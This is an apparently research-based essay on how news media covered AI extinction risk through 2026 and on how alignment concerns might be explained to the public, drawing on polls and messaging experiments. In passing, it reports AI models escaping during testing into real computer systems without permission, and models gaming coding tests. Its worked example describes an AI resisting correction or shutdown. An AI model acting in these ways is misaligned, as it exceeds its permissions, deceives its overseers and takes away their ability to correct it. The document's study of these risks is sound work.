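| Share of articles with language about danger | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Share of danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% |
| Share of danger sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% and 16% | 28% and 30.5% |

The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in attention, but the monthly averages give a rise of 6.4 times. Before the launch, the sites published about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger (37.7% of 132). Afterwards they published about 377 a month. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, they would still have published about 317, so about four-fifths of the increase in these articles came from writing more about AI and one-fifth from mentioning danger in a larger share of articles.

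Most of the dangers in this count did not involve extinction. The researchers attributed the darker tone largely to reports of fraud and other abuse, including more convincing scam emails and cheating in school exams. Some of the broad or unspecified threats may have been warnings of extinction, but the researchers did not count such warnings separately.

The articles stop on 31 May 2023, a day after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. They cover the call for a pause in March and Hinton's resignation, but almost none of the response to the statement. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. They did not claim to show that ChatGPT caused the change.

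### How much of the world's AI news is about extinction?

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos asked how often extinction comes up when reporters write about AI's harms. They used a language model to sort 16,312 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, into categories. An article could fall into more than one.

| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting harms |
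|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The researchers started with 42,853 articles about AI, many of which reported no harm. About 1,180 of them, fewer than 3%, fell into the existential category, which included extinction, loss of control and AI that acts against human interests. The period includes all of 2023, when critics were complaining that such warnings had taken over the discussion.

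The share of coverage that mentioned existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and lowest in Africa. It was 9.1% in outlets on the political right and 6.8% in outlets on the left.

These figures are rough. The model plainly misclassified about 15% of a hand-checked sample, which matters more for small categories. The researchers also failed to retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so many leading newspapers are missing or thinly represented. They gave one figure for the whole period, which can't show whether coverage rose or fell during it.

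A second count by the same team shows how much the results depend on the categories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different list of risks, which has no separate category for extinction and places it under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category appeared in 20% of the American articles, but it also covers chatbots that make mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how many stories about AI's harms concern machines out of control. Within this category, left-leaning outlets mostly published complaints such as ChatGPT's lack of a "real moral compass", while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind.

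### Autumn 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Within about a week of each other that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also admitted that models had escaped during testing and got into real computer systems without permission.

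Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. After three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he wrote on X that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts how often a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read them was probably smaller. The reporter quoted Coxon at length and included both the objection that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and his denial. She also reported the summer's break-outs, which gave readers evidence besides his word. The story contains no argument for or against the risk of extinction,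 but a news report about a resignation doesn't need one.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained more of Coxon's reasoning to readers of the technology site The Next Web. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers who see the danger keep working because they believe a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

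Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The second statement is better evidence because Hubinger was in a good position to know whether his own team had a plan, whereas the percentage is a personal judgement that nobody else can check. Stanciuc called his remarks "unprompted", but Hubinger was answering a colleague's post that millions had already seen.

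Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown the same month, and according to Axios, Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Supporting a slowdown meant agreeing with only part of what Coxon had said, because an executive can want every company to slow down together and still deny that his own is behaving irresponsibly.

The subject soon reached general audiences. In *AI Doomsday?*, an hour of The Brian Lehrer Show on the New York radio station WNYC, Will Oremus of The Atlantic discussed the "uproar" and then Andrew Prokop of Vox talked about what governments might do. By booking a politics correspondent, the producers treated extinction as a question of public policy, which hardly any reviewer did in the 1980s.

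### Journalists on the coverage

Within two weeks journalists were criticising one another's reporting. On 18 September the programme On the Media broadcast WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, in which the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman described two rival stories, one maximising AI's power and the other minimising it. He thought people on both sides risked misunderstanding the technology and what to do about it. An earlier episode, WNYC's *F@#$ the AI Overlords*, with the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow as guest, was about how even critical coverage can feed the hype.

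The Irish Times published two columns in four days. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, made the marketing objection. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". This is a fair criticism of reporting built around a resignation, because readers learn that an informed person is frightened and that others disagree, but not which premise they disagree about. Reporters could have asked Hubinger for the steps behind his 10% estimate, and asked a sceptic which of those steps was unlikely.

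The angriest critic was the technology journalist Bode (2026). In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, a post on his own website, he accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Some outlets may have said so, but neither the Associated Press nor The Next Web reported that any machine was aware, and Coxon warned about systems that can hack anything and acquire real power. Bode seems to have added the claim about awareness himself, and it is much easier to refute than the warning about hacking.

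Bode also wrote that the technology industry had persuaded the press to run this coverage. Executives did join in, but the episode began when a man leaving the industry accused his employer of recklessness. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment.

### Reviews of *The AGI Chronicles*

Kevin Roose's history of the AI companies, *The AGI Chronicles*, came out in October, a few weeks after this argument. Kirkus Reviews calls it a record of "the strangest decade in our history", in which computational statistics turned into AI "for better or for worse". In 1988 Kirkus had found science fiction fun and games in *Mind Children*. Its tone changed partly because Roose was describing companies and people that already exist, so a reviewer could recommend his history without deciding whether he is right about the next decade.

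Bacharach, in The New Republic, began by admitting that he had used a cheap version of ChatGPT to list the book's many characters. He reported that models have become accurate at this sort of task, and said the most extreme sceptics are wrong to call AI useless. This let him attack the industry without denying that its products work. Few earlier critics had tested the technology before reviewing a book about it. However, a good list of characters is evidence only of what AI can do today.

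Bacharach was less careful in discussing danger. He described the insiders' scenarios, including AI agents that hack banks and power grids, as influenced by science fiction. By then the companies' own models had already broken into real computer systems, so at least the first step of that scenario was no longer fictional. He did say the public was right to be suspicious of the industry, and according to the line under his headline, the future isn't set even if Roose is correct about the machines.

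### Five possible causes

Why did the coverage grow? Each of the usual explanations predicts a different pattern in the counts.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Does the pattern appear? |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | All AI coverage jumps after a striking new system, in many countries at once | Mostly. Coverage rose sixfold after ChatGPT, but the lasting rise in The New York Times began twelve years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
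| Famous endorsers | A jump in 2014 and 2015, in articles that name Musk or Hawking | Partly. Musk's name became more common in Britain from 2015, but AI coverage was already growing in 2009 and "existential risk" rose most clearly from about 2017 |
| Academic institutions | Growth after the Oxford institute opened in 2005 and the Cambridge centre in 2012, mainly in Britain | Weakly. The Cambridge centre dominated the British articles for a time, but there were only about 200 of them in sixteen years |
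| Insiders' testimony | Jumps after Hinton left Google in 2023 and Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, with more quoted warnings | Probably. The share of language about warnings tripled after ChatGPT, but the count doesn't separate May 2023 from the months before, and none covers 2026 |
| Organised publicity | Short peaks after open letters, with the same words in many outlets | Probably in 2023. There is no count for the letter of July 2026 |

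New capabilities are the best-supported cause of the growth in coverage of AI in general, because the evidence for them goes beyond timing. At most of the 18 sites studied in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, between 50% and 75% of the AI articles published after ChatGPT's launch mentioned it by name. That would be hard to explain if the launch had only coincided with the rise in coverage. The articles that didn't mention ChatGPT still outnumbered all the AI articles the sites had published in the six months before the launch, so it probably drew attention to other kinds of AI as well.

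That doesn't explain why reporters wrote about extinction in particular. A reporter who tries a chatbot sees that it writes well and may think of exam cheating or lost jobs, but someone else usually has to suggest that its successors could kill everyone. In 2023 the insiders and the organisers of open letters did so, in a form that was easy to report. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explained that the statement on extinction was only 22 words long because its signatories didn't agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. The organiser, Dan Hendrycks, said he had not wanted to push for a long list of remedies. A statement that short fits easily into a news story, and both the Review and Nerlich printed it in full.

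The famous endorsers and the institutes seem to have affected whom reporters quoted more than how much they wrote about extinction risk. That may still have mattered, because when ChatGPT appeared, reporters who wanted someone to explain the danger already had people to call who had spent years preparing their answers.

### Why dates can't settle it

The first difficulty is that the possible causes occurred close together. Fast and Horvitz called the reason for the rise in 2009 unclear, but noted that it followed the revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had discussed the long-term future of AI. Annual totals can't separate the effect of a new capability from the effect of something closer to institutional publicity. Horvitz was also not a disinterested judge, since he had co-chaired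 the panel behind the meeting.

It is harder to tell what caused coverage to grow in September 2026, because OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, the same day Coxon resigned. A graph of articles per week would show the same jump whichever event caused it.

One cause can also produce another. Coxon resigned because of what he thought the models would soon be able to do, so his testimony was partly a result of new capabilities. He would have had little to warn about if AI had stopped improving in 2020, but the same capabilities might have frightened fewer people if he had kept quiet. If so, both were necessary, and it makes no sense to ask how much of the coverage each one caused.

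Sometimes the media prompt public warnings about AI. In May 2014, Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in The Independent that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake in history. They timed the article to the release of the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, not to an advance in AI. Heavy coverage may also encourage people to speak up, because a resignation letter has more effect when reporters are already interested.

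Finally, people looking for causes tend to start with a peak in coverage and look for what happened just before it. According to the Fortune story, both companies had already lost prominent employees over safety. A fair test of whether insiders' testimony increased coverage would count the articles that followed each of those departures, including any the press ignored.

Researchers could learn more by examining the articles' content, as the ChatGPT study did. They could record whether each article about extinction from the weeks around 8 September 2026 mentions Coxon, the Navier–Stokes proof, the summer's break-outs or the July letter. If his testimony caused the growth, most of the additional articles should name him, at least at first. The Associated Press story on his resignation describes the break-outs but not the letter, even though more than 1,100 of his peers had signed it six weeks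 earlier. That is only one article, but it suggests that one person's resignation may be easier to report on than a letter signed by many people who stay in their jobs.

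## How should alignment concerns be explained to the public, on this evidence?

In a poll conducted less than three weeks after Coxon resigned, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Anyone explaining the alignment problem to Americans is therefore talking mostly to people who are already uneasy about AI, but who may not know what the problem is or care about it enough to change their vote.

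### Concern and priority

Other polls that autumn found similar unease. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults held that view and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

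AI came much lower when pollsters asked about voting. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a second AP-NORC poll, from October, in which 85% of adults put the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. People could choose several issues, so 35% is still a large share. A question that allows only one answer tests priorities more strictly. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues.

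The pollsters had also suggested the idea of a threat to survival by asking about it. The research group Rethink Priorities points out that an open question is more likely to pick up the threats people think of unprompted. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the answers to such a question. The Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted anyone who mentioned AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

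The Observatory surveyed only about 300 people, through a website that pays respondents, and warned that some didn't take the questions seriously. It thought the 34% meant little by itself. The rise is better evidence, because the method stayed the same and a ten-point jump between samples of that size is unlikely to be chance.

When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Alignment is mainly about the second danger, so a speaker can't assume that an audience afraid of AI has alignment in mind.

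### What a warning changes

The most direct test of a stark message took place at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people filled in the same survey before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

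| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Twenty-nine people went up and only six went down, whereas random wavering would have produced about as many falls as rises. The event probably changed people's views, though there was no control group and some of them may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They had also chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title, and about half of the audience didn't complete both surveys. The fall among experts comes from two people, too few to interpret.

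Written warnings also have some effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society. Their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. This is strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure by how much. The readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after, which may explain part of that change.

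The articles clearly made readers gloomier about AI, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they made readers more worried about loss of control, the central danger in the alignment problem. A campaigner who measures only general concern could miss this difference.

Smaller studies have similar results but are easier to doubt. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a study with 100 participants, short explainers influenced people's concern about AI risks and their support for regulation, but people may claim to be convinced out of politeness. The Existential Risk Observatory tested news articles and videos on American and Dutch participants by asking them about causes of extinction before and after they saw the material. *AI x-risk in the news*, its follow-up, added a scale of concern from 0 to 10. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction,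 so these tests need a second survey weeks later.

In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues randomly assigned 718 other people to read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. Some read that nobody understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference. The wording seems to have little effect on opinion in one sitting, though repeated exposure might still matter. A writer who worries about words like "think" can therefore choose whichever wording is more accurate.

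### Which topics make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

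A message's theme mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach works for an advocacy group, the Seismic Foundation, but the result was inconvenient for people worried about extinction, including the team themselves. A bigger limitation is that the ranking is relative, so the theme in last place might still persuade many people. What people say would make them sign a petition is also only a guide to what they would do. Three messages per theme is few, and a single one about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health considerably.

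### Stark or measured messages?

Soares argues for stark messages in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He wants people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He predicts that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and that they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats the threat as obvious and serious.

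Trippenbach and colleagues predict that most of the public will notice a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but then dismiss it, because reminders of death make people defensive. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

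The Harvard survey is some evidence against the prediction of defensiveness, since nobody who knew only a little about the subject lowered their estimate. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* also found that in 2023, 59% of Americans agreed with the stark statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 26% disagreed. The ranking of messages supports Trippenbach and colleagues, at least for campaigns that need signatures. They also found that worldwide searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous warnings, while reports of suicides linked to chatbots led to much larger peaks in searches for that subject.

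The history is also mixed on whether mild wording helps. Bostrom's measured claim that superintelligence need not be near let doubtful reviewers recommend his book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well, although several critics complained about its tone. The open letter of January 2015 was mildly worded but still drew alarming headlines.

None of these studies settles the dispute, because none compared a stark and a measured version of the same argument. Researchers could make that comparison by randomly giving people one version or the other, then asking a month later what they believe, what they remember and whether they have acted on it. They would also need to check whether the stark version made people care less about present harms, although Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of that in their experiments.

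But part of the disagreement is about the facts, and testing messages can't resolve that part. Soares thinks survival is very unlikely, so he believes the book's title. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would be lying if they repeated the title. They can still follow his advice about embarrassment by saying, "I think there's a one-in-ten chance that this kills everyone, and I don't think anyone should take that chance."

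### Tone, numbers, scenarios and messengers

In November 2026, the blogger Alex Wennerberg criticized experts for describing the danger of AI too casually or too cautiously. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) wrote that Hubinger had presented a risk above 10% that AI would kill all humans as if it were "a fun little factoid", while the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had obscured the threat in a long tweet full of qualifications. He thought the protest group Stop AI was at least clear, with posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

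Wennerberg assumed the researchers were sincere and asked why they couldn't convince others of it. He answered that most people who expected the end of the world would be frantic. That is a plausible account of how the researchers sound, but it's one reader's reaction. A calm manner is also poor evidence of insincerity, since we want surgeons to be calm. Listeners still deserve an explanation, so Hubinger, who works for a company that builds the technology, should say why he works there when he gives the number. The Stop AI poster is clear, but it expresses a certainty that few researchers have.

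Shlegeris wrote that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would stop readers from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. Someone who remembers only "20%" and "dead" will badly misreport him. A shorter version would be, "I think there's about a one-in-five chance that within a year an AI its makers can't control will have killed you, enslaved you or otherwise stopped you from living normally." This keeps the outcomes and the time limit, because those qualifications change the meaning. Explainers can drop qualifications that only protect the speaker from criticism.

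Speakers who quote a probability should also say who gave it, to what question, and under what assumptions, because the public learns little from the figure alone. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5%, while the median member of the Harvard audience chose 40–60% before the talk. The Harvard question told people to assume that nobody obstructed the companies, which the researchers' question did not.

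Scenarios have a different weakness, because the details that help readers imagine the danger also make the whole story less likely. In one branch of AI 2027, as Wennerberg quotes it, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. A speaker should present a scenario as an illustration and say which step it illustrates. A real incident is usually a better choice, because the audience can look it up.

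The choice of messenger matters if people judge a claim by who makes it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so executives look like bad messengers. Politicians may not be much better, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently expect praise from former security officials to help. The page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries praise from such officials, including one from the Department of Homeland Security.

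A speaker's fame may help less than people assume. In one of the Observatory's tests, a CNBC article mostly about Stephen Hawking had unremarkable effects, while a CNN video that was mostly an interview with James Barrat did well. But the two items differed in much more than the speaker. A proper test would attribute the same text to different people, such as an executive, a professor and a retired general.

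The table separates advice that somebody has tested from advice that rests on polls or on how earlier books fared.

| Advice | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choose accurate wording and don't expect words like "think" to sway readers | Randomised experiment | One reading session |
| Begin with jobs or children if the aim is a petition | Ranking experiment | Measures what people say they would do |
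| Explain the argument to newcomers, who change their minds most | Before-and-after survey | No control group, self-selected audience |
| Don't rely on company leaders | Polls on trust | Nobody varied the messenger |
| Leave out dates the argument doesn't need | History: Bostrom and Kurzweil | Their books differed in many other ways |
| Say early that the machine needn't be conscious | History: Searle's review of Bostrom | Bostrom did say so, and Searle ignored it |
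| Avoid comparisons with films | History: Skynet in news reports | Films also make the idea familiar |
| State the danger plainly and seriously | Soares's experience and Wennerberg's complaint | Untested |

### A worked example

Suppose someone writes this short statement of the alignment problem:

> By 2030 AI will become conscious. Like Skynet in *The Terminator*, it will see people as a threat and destroy us.

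The writer should first remove consciousness:

> By 2030 AI will plan better than people do. Like Skynet in *The Terminator*, it will have goals that nobody chose, and it will destroy us to achieve them.

This answers Searle, because a machine can plan well and have a bad goal without feeling anything. The change may matter more to reviewers than to the public. Only about 5% of the Americans who disagreed with the extinction statement in Rethink Priorities' survey argued that AI couldn't do harm because it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. The new version still doesn't explain why the goals would be wrong, and it still has a deadline.

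Next comes the date:

> If companies build AI that plans better than people do, it may have goals that nobody chose and may destroy us to achieve them, like Skynet in *The Terminator*.

Without a deadline, critics can no longer refute the statement by waiting until 2031, and a list of failed forecasts doesn't count against it. Changing "will" to "may" also answers the objection that the statement is too certain. But the statement now gives no reason to hurry, so anyone who thinks the matter is urgent has to argue for that separately, with evidence about how fast AI is improving.

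Removing Skynet leaves a gap, because the film was doing the work of an explanation. The writer has to supply a real one:

> Companies train AI by rewarding results, and nobody can yet reliably check what goals it has learned. Some models have learned to pass coding tests without solving the problem. If a future AI plans better than people and has learned the wrong goal, it may resist correction, because changing the AI or switching it off would stop it from achieving that goal. It could then do enormous harm, and might even kill everyone.

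A critic can't fairly call this a film plot, since the example is real and each sentence gives a reason for the next. Saying that the models "cheat" would have invited an argument about whether a program can cheat.

Several objections remain. In Rethink Priorities' survey, 8.8% of those who disagreed said that AI would stay under our control, and the statement is only that it may not. Barnett and colleagues would answer that training on human writing and constant correction will probably produce acceptable goals. Marcus would ask how the machine could kill every last person. Many respondents in the survey thought other threats were more pressing, and describing the problem can't refute that. The writer can add a sentence that doesn't answer these objections but tells readers what the disagreement is about: "Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about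 whether people would notice and fix the problem in time."

### Persuading and informing

Nearly all of these studies measured persuasion, meaning whether people became more worried or more willing to act. By this measure, a false but frightening message would have counted as a success. Hou and colleagues tested whether participants understood what they had read, but only to exclude those who hadn't read carefully.

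Kestin and Soares saw it as a good sign that people left the event more confident in their estimates. Confidence rose most among those who had known little beforehand, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. They may have understood the problem better or may just have heard a good speaker, and the survey had no question that required them to explain the argument.

A test of informing would ask readers to restate the claim, pick the step they find weakest and say what evidence would change their minds. Someone who passed could be less worried than before. An honest communicator has to accept that outcome, and should also concede several points without waiting for a critic to raise them:

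- Nobody has caught an AI trying to kill everyone. The break-ins of 2026 show that models can do things nobody asked for and that companies' controls can fail.
- The probabilities are personal judgements, and well-informed people give very different ones.
- Many forecasts about AI have failed, including some by people who now warn about it.
- Today's chatbots usually understand what people mean, which is some reason for hope, though understanding a wish is different from acting on it.

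These concessions may weaken campaigners' case less than they fear. Kestin raised objections throughout the Harvard conversation, including the argument that models trained on human writing might be easier to align, and newcomers still became more worried. However, this was only one event, and nobody ran a version without the objections for comparison.

Campaigners should also be honest in how they use the finding about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help prevent catastrophe. They acknowledge that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. Campaigners who mainly fear extinction can reasonably begin with children's safety if they genuinely care about it, but they should also tell supporters about their larger fear.
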